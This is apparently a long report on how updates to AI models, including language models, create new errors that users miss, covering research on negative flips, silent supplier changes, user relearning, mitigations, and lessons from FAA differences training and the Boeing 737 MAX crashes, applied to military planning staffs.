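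Echterhoff and colleagues add that a change in the model's answer matters even when both versions are wrong, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For example, an officer who knows that his tool confuses two similarly named villages can correct for it, but that knowledge won't help him if an update makes the tool confuse two other villages instead.

Sheng and Lu measured six updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks. They treat the sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The other five give these ranges:

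| Benchmark | Old-correct flip rate | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| GPQA (harder multiple choice) | 29–47% | +1.1 to +7.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3–24% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every comparison included negative flips, meaning questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. The highest negative flip rates mostly come from weak models. The 55% rate comes from a Mistral model that had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old right answers were probably lucky. An armed force would presumably use a tool that is right most of the time, so the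 lowest rate, 2.6%, is a better guide. But even a rate that low could multiply the errors in work where the old tool had almost never failed.

These models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They were released between 2023 and 2025 and answered without the separate reasoning phase that many newer systems use.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) has figures for much stronger models. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three of its benchmarks:

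| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 accuracy | Change in average, points | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 63.4% | +2.3 | 5.0% |
| Omni-MATH, hard problems | 45.7% | +7.3 | 6.0% |
| IFBench | 62.8% | +1.9 | 8.3% |

The last column is a share of all items, so it is comparable with Yan and colleagues' rate but not with Sheng and Lu's. Dividing it by GPT-5.4's accuracy gives a very rough rate of 8 to 13% among the items GPT-5.4 answered correctly. The following model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Omni-MATH and IFBench, yet 9.0% and 6.7% of their items, respectively, reliably improved. Flips therefore still occur with stronger models. The benchmarks contain no staff summaries or estimates, so an armed force would have to measure the rates for its own work.

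### Predicting which answers will flip

A supplier that could predict the flips could warn users about them. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence predicted flips. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. Users therefore can't assume that new mistakes will appear where the old model was unsure.

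The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier maths. On harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

Most of these tests covered only items that the old model had got right, and in real use nobody knows in advance which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all items, the score for new-model confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Scores for some of the comparisons between models fell less, such as one on HumanEval that went from 0.80 to 0.76. All these signals need numbers from inside the model that closed commercial services don't expose, so a headquarters that rents such a service would depend on its supplier to calculate the signals.

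### Changes behind an unchanged name

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list changes that suppliers can make to the model itself, to the system around it, or to the product that users see. Some of these, with invented effects on the planning staff's tool, are:

| What changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Model weights, including compression to save money | New mistakes in any kind of output |
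| System prompt (standing instructions added to every request) | An instruction to be brief strips caveats from summaries |
| Retrieval sources | Estimates draw on last month's reports |
| Safety filter | Summaries omit passages about weapons |
| Routing between models | Long documents go to a cheaper, weaker model |

Changes in tone matter too. If officers read cautious wording as a cue to check, they lose that cue when a new version sounds equally sure of everything. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 showed much less restraint in giving advice than its predecessor, but the overall score hid the drop. GPT-5.4 later regained most of the lost restraint. The test used 30 emotional-support scenarios with another language model as judge, so it is weak evidence about military advice, but it does show that an update can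 change a model's manner without the overall score revealing it.

Version names give only partial protection against hidden model changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine suppliers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names. Five documented a way to stay on a fixed version, and only two published a list of which version each general name referred to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered the general name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Even a fixed version name doesn't guarantee that the filters or routing around the model stay the same. These findings cover what suppliers disclose, so they can't show how often suppliers make hidden changes.

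*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes from outside. The researchers queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and flagged dates when the probabilities the models assigned to words shifted abruptly. They had no confirmation from the providers, and a shift in probabilities may not change any answer that matters to a user.

In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the responses of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the problem, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), apparently describing the same episode, mentions misrouted requests and stray characters in the output. Such faults are hard to find because most answers are still normal. Even at the peak rate, if the bugs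 had struck requests at random, a test of ten questions would have missed them 17% of the time. The same year, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in three incidents.

### What developers can do

Developers can penalise new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

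new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary penalty for the new model's errors. D is the same penalty, counted only on examples the old model got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, an error on an example the old model got right is penalized twice as heavily as a repeated error. The researchers tested this on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. Compatibility could be raised somewhat with little loss of performance, but raising it to a high level reduced performance considerably more. Without D, compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Those cases are extreme because the old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

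The same extra weighting worked poorly in Yan and colleagues' larger image networks. It cut the all-item flip rate from 6.4% to 5.7% on one dataset but raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. They had more success with focal distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, especially on items the old one got right. On the first dataset, flips fell to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Bansal and colleagues had found that imitation worked less well than extra weighting, perhaps because their old models were too weak to be worth imitating. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also aims to reduce flips, but in image classifiers that have to learn new categories.

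For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues train a small add-on for each task. Training moves the model closer to the new model where it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and closer to the old one where it is wrong. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut flips on the passage-ending task by about 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The method did badly when the old model performed poorly. One old model solved only 3.4% of a set of maths problems, and compatibility training lowered its successor's score from 30% to 27% while barely reducing flips. The method also needs training examples for each task, which a supplier may not have for military estimates.

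Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending 10% of requests back. Signals from comparing the models caught 27 to 31% of the flips, compared with about 10% for random selection, but only one case showed a clear net gain in accuracy (1.8 points). Sending a request back also loses any improvement the new model would have made on it. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the signals after seeing how they performed.

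Choosing a model by type of work may be simpler. If the planning staff's tool used the old model for summaries and the new one for estimates, it would make 8 + 4 = 12 errors a month, fewer than either model alone. The staff would again miss only 8 of them, without changing its habits. This works only if the supplier keeps both models available and someone has measured each on both kinds of work.

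Deciding whether to accept an update also requires those measurements. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block an update if it fails a set standard. The planning staff's update would pass a gate based on overall accuracy, so summaries need their own standard. Testing 200 summaries with known answers and blocking the update at five or more errors would catch a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% about nine times in ten. About one time in twenty, it would wrongly block an update whose error rate was still 1%.

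## Whether users notice an update and relearn

When an update passes a supplier's tests but introduces new errors, only the officers who use the tool can still catch them. To do so, they have to notice that something has changed, then doubt the cues they learned on the old model, find out where the new one makes errors, and start checking there. They could fail at any of these steps.

### The box-sorting game

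Bansal and colleagues studied whether users notice an update and relearn, under conditions that made relearning easy. They paid online workers to play 150 rounds of a game with an AI partner called Marvin. In each round, Marvin recommended labelling a box defective or not defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always produced the right label but earned nothing.

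Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, a heavy penalty meant to imitate high-stakes work. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as always pressing "compute". Players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong.

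Players couldn't judge the boxes themselves because the researchers had generated the right labels at random, which kept differences in expertise out of the results. But they could see each box's colour, shape and size, and Marvin's errors followed a rule based on such features. For example, it might get every blue square wrong.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% in one of three ways:

- same errors: Marvin still failed only on blue squares, but less often
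- compatible: Marvin now failed on a smaller group, such as small blue squares, and made no new errors
- incompatible: Marvin now failed on some boxes that it used to get right.

Compatible updates improved teams' results. Teams given an incompatible update did worse than teams whose AI was not updated, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Their results dropped after the update and then stabilized as players learned the new rule.

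The pay-offs explain the drop. The table gives expected earnings per 100 boxes, assuming an incompatible update puts all of Marvin's errors in boxes that the player used to accept.

| Player's strategy | Before | After compatible update | After incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Follow the old rule | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Follow the new rule | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

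After the incompatible update, a player who remembers the old rule perfectly does worse than one who never learned any rule. He still computes the blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts all of Marvin's new errors.

Players in the game got far more help noticing errors than staff officers get. A player who accepted a wrong answer lost 16 cents immediately, while an officer who passes on a wrong summary may never hear about it. If a player kept using the old rule after the update, about 19% of the recommendations he accepted would be wrong, so he would meet his first new error after accepting about five.

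### Noticing a change that nobody announces

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. They recruited 252 people online to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits with a face-recognition tool. Each person did eight searches, and for each the researchers secretly used either a 2017 model or a much better one from 2021. After each search from the second on, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

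Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't, so their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was about zero. Yet the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one only 20, and the screen showed the counts for both searches. Participants paid more attention to how accurate each search had seemed, which depended on the photo as well as the model.

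Participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they could sense better output without realizing that it came from a different model. An officer has months to get to know a tool, which should help him notice an update, but nobody asks him after each summary whether the model has changed.

The signs of a change in a language model can be small, as a case from September 2026 shows. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff date. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those days its comments were also 16% longer on average, and it scored the proposed reforms lower (3.41 against 3.67). The researchers suspect that a different model or configuration was running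 under the same name.

They note that a model's own report of its cutoff date does not reliably identify the model. But the differences in length and scores showed up only in averages over many answers, so someone using the chat window could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself. An officer could ask his tool the same question every morning and look further if the answer changed, though an unchanged answer would not prove that the model was the same.

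### How many checks it takes

The planning staff's update raised the error rate in summaries from 1% to 4%. An officer could detect this with a sequential test, which lets him stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. He keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- a wrong summary adds ln(4% ÷ 1%), or 1.39
- a right summary subtracts ln(99% ÷ 96%), or 0.031.

If the score reaches ln(95 ÷ 5), or 2.94, he concludes that the error rate has risen to 4%. If it falls to −2.94, he concludes that the rate is still 1%. These limits keep the risk of either wrong conclusion to about 5%. Three errors in the first 42 summaries would be enough for him to conclude that the rate has risen, and 96 correct summaries in a row would be enough to conclude that it hasn't.

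The average number of checks is roughly the average final score divided by the average change per check. If the rate has risen, the final score averages 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65, and each check adds an average of 0.026, so the test takes about 100 checks. If the rate is still 1%, it takes about 160. The true averages are somewhat higher, because a single error can push the score well past the limit.

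A less formal approach doesn't save much work. An officer needs 74 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at the new rate. At the old rate, the same number of checks would have given him a 52% chance, so a single error is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

Officers who follow their training and skip the summaries make none of these checks, so they never start the test. If they checked 20 summaries a week despite the rule, the test would take about five weeks. In that time the tool would produce about 37 wrong summaries, of which they would catch 4.

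Several headquarters that use the same version of a tool could share the work of checking its summaries. If ten staffs each checked ten summaries a week, they would have 100 results after the first week, and the checks would take each staff less than an hour. They would have to pick the summaries at random, because officers who choose for themselves will tend to pick the ones that already look suspicious.

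### Doubting the old cues

People lose trust in a system when they see it fail. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers lowered users' trust, and the loss persisted in later interactions. When the confident errors affected only one type of input, trust fell for that type. This is encouraging, because an officer whose tool gets worse at summaries should doubt the summaries and not everything else. But he has to see the errors first, and at 20 checks a week and a 4% error rate, finding five would take about six weeks.

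*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) makes a more pessimistic claim, that users often keep their trust in a system even when an update makes it worse. It credits this finding to Zhang and colleagues, citing *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems*, on pages 379 to 390 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference on intelligent user interfaces. But dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists other papers on those pages, including one on driver drowsiness (369 to 379) and one on charts of data over time (380 to 389). The reference is therefore wrong at least in part, and the paper may not exist. The claim could still be true, but this citation should not count as evidence for it.

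In the first experiment in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), online workers judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, with advice from an AI model that highlighted the two features behind each prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced that the model was updating and made everyone wait. The updated model made the same predictions for everyone, but for some participants it highlighted the same features the old model would have, and for others it highlighted mostly different ones.

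Wang and Yin found that participants noticed when the explanations changed, but found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often participants followed the advice. In a second experiment, participants predicted loan defaults, a subject they knew more about. Their stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed, but again their use of the advice did not reliably change.

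This shows that people can notice a change, and even report higher or lower trust in a model, without acting differently. It doesn't show that they would keep following advice that had become worse, because every group got the same advice and participants never learned whether it was right. The loan result is more worrying for a staff, because if an update makes a tool's reasoning sound more like an officer's own, he may trust it more even though its estimates are no better.

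### Finding out where the new model errs

An officer who notices that the tool now treats a case differently may still be unable to tell why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before a diagnostic system is updated and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and she can't inspect the system's reasoning to find out. Hatherley calls this update opacity, which occurs when even experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

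Ordinary explanations of a model's output don't remove update opacity, because they cover only the current version. The philosopher Hatherley suggests that developers work on explanations that compare two versions, but he warns that these would only approximate the real reasons and could make users overconfident. He predicts, but has not measured, that update opacity will lengthen the time users take to relearn a system and so increase the mistakes they make in the meantime.

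One objection is that human advisers also change their minds, and medical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why his advice has changed, that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The first reply needs adjusting for language models. An officer can ask a model why its answer differs from last month's and get a plausible reason, but the new model generally has no access to how the old one worked.

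An officer may not need to know why a model has changed. Players in the box-sorting game relearned Marvin's errors without knowing how it worked, because they could see where it failed. A table showing that summaries now contain errors four times as often would be enough for a planning staff to change what they check. Knowing the reason would help mainly with work the table doesn't cover. If officers knew that the new model tends to skip the second half of long documents, they could predict trouble with long translations too.

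Without such information, people make up their own theories. In their second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying portraits, for two weeks after the site added the new face-recognition model. The users knew the model was new and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody told them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19.

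Their explanations conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. Two suspected the old model was influenced by soldiers' caps. One thought it was slower, although both models took the same time, apparently because it returned more results to scroll through. Another speculated that the new model could read writing on the photos. If officers each form a different theory about an updated tool, they will check different things, and their commander won't know which errors they are likely to miss.

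### Changing what people do

Even a correct belief about an update may not change habits. In the first study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants who thought the model had switched spent no more time on a search and compared no more photos. They scrolled through about two more results, but this was the only significant difference among four measures and could easily be chance. The model's outputs had more effect. With the new model, people spent 17 seconds less on each search and found 63% of the matches it offered, compared with 56% for the old model.

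Habits with language models also form early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 people and OpenAI's chatbots, recorded in 2023 and 2024. Users settled into their own ways of wording requests within a few sessions, and phrases they used early on were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting again.

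This suggests that a new model can weaken old habits. But these users chose to switch and knew they had, and people who try a new model may already be keener to experiment. Zhu and colleagues say their data can't establish causes. They studied how people phrase requests, not whether they check the answers, and rewording a prompt takes much less effort than opening a source document. Their result gives no reason to expect a silent update to have the same effect.

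### Notices, lists and examples

The planning staff's supplier could announce the update by saying only that the model has changed, which would at least tell officers when to start a sequential test. But the notice may also reassure them. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and colleagues in which telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures. This is a second-hand report from a paper with at least one faulty reference, but if it is accurate, such a notice could make officers check less when they should check more.

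Quoting an accuracy figure could do more harm. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depends on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe, and that observed accuracy can change the effect of stated accuracy. The planning staff's notice would report a rise in accuracy, and officers who skip the summaries would see nothing to contradict it.

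A list of changed behaviour is more useful because it can show which tasks the AI now does less reliably. Hatherley discusses "update cards", which would describe new error patterns, biases and limits to users after each update. Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) compared commercial AI services before and after updates and listed the kinds of input on which each had improved most and least. Their example is a newspaper whose image service gets worse at the kind of historic photos that fill its archive.

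For the planning staff, the card needs only two lines, giving the old and new error rates for summaries and for estimates. Hatherley warns that developers often fail to revise their documentation, that general statistics may not help with a particular decision, and that cards become impractical if a model changes every other day. He does not test whether users who read such a card make better decisions.

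The evidence on side-by-side examples is better. Solomon and colleagues had 280 people train a simple computer agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed an updated agent. One group got the update automatically, with only a notice. The others watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the agents play on either the board they had given corrections on, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

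When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with only 42.0% for those who saw their own board again. The second group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), so asking officers which kind of example they prefer wouldn't show which kind works.

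The comparison with the bare notice is less informative because people who received only the notice had no chance to reject an update. They ended up with worse agents (an average score of 8.1, against 9.8 for those who saw the biggest difference), but the lack of choice could explain some or all of the gap.

A grid game differs greatly from a military estimate, but the method is easy to copy. Trainers could show officers a document with the old model's correct summary and the new model's wrong one, and ask them to find the mistake. They should also include an estimate that only the new model gets right, or officers may conclude that the update has made everything worse. They should give the error rates too, because an example doesn't show how common an error is. To find these examples, someone has to mark both models' answers on the same work, which is possible only if the old model is still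 available or someone has kept its outputs.

Any of these methods fails if officers ignore the notice. Mohanty and colleagues review research on ordinary software, in which people often found update messages unclear and avoided updates they expected to disrupt their work. Officers can't avoid an update made on the supplier's servers, but they can still delete the notice, and they may have good reason to. If a supplier sends a notice every month and staff check 100 summaries each time, at 5 minutes a summary, the checks take 100 hours a year. If only two of the twelve updates affect the summaries, officers will find nothing new after the other ten and will probably stop checking.

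A central team could prevent much of this by first testing each update on tasks with known answers. It could log every change for anyone who wants to look, but notify officers only when the error rate for some kind of work has moved enough to change what they should check. The notice could begin with the instruction "check single-document summaries from today" and end with the version number.

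## Aircraft differences training and the Boeing 737 MAX

When a manufacturer changes an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether pilots can read about the change or have to practise flying with it. This instruction is called differences training because it covers only what has changed between the version a pilot already flies and the new one. An officer needs similar training when a supplier updates his language-model tool. Aviation's procedure is far more developed than anything in the box-sorting game, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots learned about a new flight-control function only after the first of two crashes.

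### How the FAA decides what pilots must relearn

The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-53C, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), sets out the current procedure. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, which pilots already fly, and a candidate aircraft, the new version. The manufacturer then lists the differences between the two in a table, notes whether each one affects how the aircraft flies or what pilots have to do, and proposes a level of training for it. A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff tests these proposals and can require more training.

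The tests use pilots who are current on the base aircraft. In the simplest one, they fly a check in the base aircraft and then in the candidate, with no training on the candidate. If they pass, reading or a lesson is enough. A harder test, also without training, compares how the two aircraft handle. If the pilots can't fly it acceptably, the FAA requires a separate type rating (the qualification to fly a particular type of aircraft) for the candidate. If they can, the board tries the manufacturer's differences course. Pilots take the course and a check, then fly realistic trips with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control, because a short check covers only some of the skills they need. The FAA and the manufacturer agree in advance on what counts as a pass.

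The results place each difference on one of five levels. The examples below come from the circular.

| Level | How pilots train | When this is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read a bulletin or manual page | The difference is obvious once pointed out, or harmless if forgotten | Take-off guidance bars start at 12° instead of 8° |
| B | Lecture, video or computer lesson | Systems work alike, but pilots need help to understand the difference | A new audio system |
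| C | Practise on a device that reproduces a system | Pilots must master one system or task | A new way of tuning radios |
| D | Practise manoeuvres in real time in a more advanced device | Pilots must combine several skills | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Use a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | The whole task differs greatly | A head-up display, in some cases |

Checking has its own five levels, from no check at the time of training to a full test of proficiency. A difference between aircraft can therefore require practice on a training device but only a written exam afterwards. The most demanding row in the table sets the minimum for the whole aircraft. The board can also require pilots to practise a rare emergency at set intervals.

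Two of these boundaries matter for the MAX. A notice is enough only if nothing dangerous happens when a pilot forgets it or never reads it. Level B is the highest level that needs no training device, so an airline can teach it on a laptop.

### A new function that pilots didn't know about

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to modify its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the new engines were too big to fit in the old position under the wings. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

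Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. If a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

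MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for moderately high speeds and extended it to low speeds in March 2016. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the largest single movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and did not change its rating.

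Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the change. It made Level B training a design objective for the MAX, and agreed to discount each one sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older function, the speed trim system. According to an email recording the meeting, emphasising MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing also dropped a proposed cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, reasoning that the existing speed trim light would cover it.

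On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators and customers as new. The committee accepts that regulators and some airlines knew of MCAS, but says Boeing played it down. Telling the regulator's engineers that MCAS existed also did not tell pilots what it would do when a sensor failed.

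Under the FAA's procedure, a difference gets a training level only if it affects safety or what pilots need to know or do. If the manufacturer presents a function as working in the background, the function can be left out of the table before anyone tests whether pilots can cope with it. The course can then omit the most important item even if the rest of the procedure works as intended.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

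Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and act at once to relieve the force on the controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would see it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and then turning a wheel by hand. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they followed FAA guidance.

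Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. Pilots felt the force on the controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the NTSB found that the tests left out the sensor failure that might set MCAS off, so Boeing had tested whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabiliser when little else was wrong. On a real flight, the faulty sensor reading would also trigger a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

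Boeing also had some evidence that pilots might respond slowly to MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing never shared this with the FAA, airlines or their pilots. One slow response doesn't show how often other pilots would be slow, but it was a good reason to test more crews under realistic conditions.

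In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB criticised the agency's guidance and Boeing's use of it because the guidance did not adequately account for several alerts occurring at once. Since the flaw was in the guidance, it could affect other aircraft too.

### Three crews and the same fault

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The accidents killed 346 people in total, and a diver died during the recovery in Indonesia. A third crew had survived the same fault, in which the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight.

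| Flight | Official notice of the fault? | Sensor error | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | No | about 20° | Used the cutout switches, restored power, cut it again and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | No | about 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements with electric trim, but not the last few fully | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | about 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches, then restored power | Crashed |

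The notice was an emergency directive that the FAA issued on 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash. It warned that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. It said they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the controls before moving the cutout switches. The directive didn't require simulator practice or mention MCAS, which Boeing named in a message to airlines a few days later.

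The Ethiopian captain faced the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings almost immediately after takeoff. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. He partly countered this with electric trim and fully countered a second push, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they moved them. The NTSB notes that the crew then had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

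The pilots now had no electric trim, and air loads can make the hand wheel very hard to turn at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up electric trim movements, which suggests someone had restored power. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

This is consistent with a crew who remembered the main instruction but had never practised it in an aircraft already badly out of trim. Practice might have taught them to remove more of the load before cutting the power, even with alarms sounding. But the case can't show that lack of practice caused the failure. The NTSB said it left analysis of the pilots' actions to the foreign investigators. The sensor error was much larger than on the Lion Air flights, and no comparable crew with simulator training faced the same fault.

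The crew of the previous Lion Air flight had no notice of MCAS and no practice with it, yet they landed after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit joined the effort to solve the problem. The captain then told an engineer about the conflicting readings and a warning light, but the aircraft flew again with the fault, so the next crew faced the same problem even though the previous crew had worked out a fix.

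### Return to service

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once for each high reading, and leave pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA also stopped accepting a computer lesson alone and required MAX pilots to train in a full flight simulator before flying the aircraft again. In the simulator, they practised handling a runaway stabiliser and trimming by hand, saw MCAS operate, and dealt with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that set off several alerts.

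The FAA also changed who takes part in the tests. The ACT ARC, an airline training committee that advises the FAA, had noted that the boards generally used FAA inspectors as test pilots. According to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, a December 2021 policy requires the boards to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience when they evaluate large airliners. Inspectors may fly better than the pilots who will fly the aircraft in service, so testing only inspectors could make a weak course look adequate.

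To address the other failures, the 2025 circular adds that manufacturers should describe any system on a large airliner that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it fails and how it alerts pilots. For airliners with 30 or more seats, they should also justify their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond to serious failures. The circular is voluntary guidance, although complying with the laws behind it is mandatory.

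Better training would have removed only one of the causes. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) attributes the crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and weak FAA oversight. A simulator course in 2017 might have saved lives, but an MCAS that compared readings from its two sensors would have prevented the emergency. The benefit of a course would also have depended on what it covered. If it had copied Boeing's simulator tests, pilots would have practised a clear-cut runaway stabiliser without the alarms, which they would still have first encountered in flight.

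### Using the method on a language-model update

For a military staff, the most useful part of the FAA's procedure is the test of people who know only the old version. Trainers could give officers a batch of outputs from the old model and another from the new one, without saying what had changed. After the planning staff's update, officers who still checked only the estimates would accept 89% of the wrong outputs, up from 17%, and so fail the test. They would fail even if the supplier called the update minor. The test should use ordinary officers, for the same reason the FAA brought in airline pilots.

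After a result like this, a simple notice would also not be enough, because an officer who missed or forgot it would keep passing on wrong summaries. Hatherley's proposed update cards would tell AI users what has changed, so they would be Level A on the FAA's scale. A fuller differences course would explain that errors had moved to the summaries, have officers find some of them in a realistic batch of work, and then test a different group who had taken the same course. Trainers would also count how many correct outputs officers rejected.

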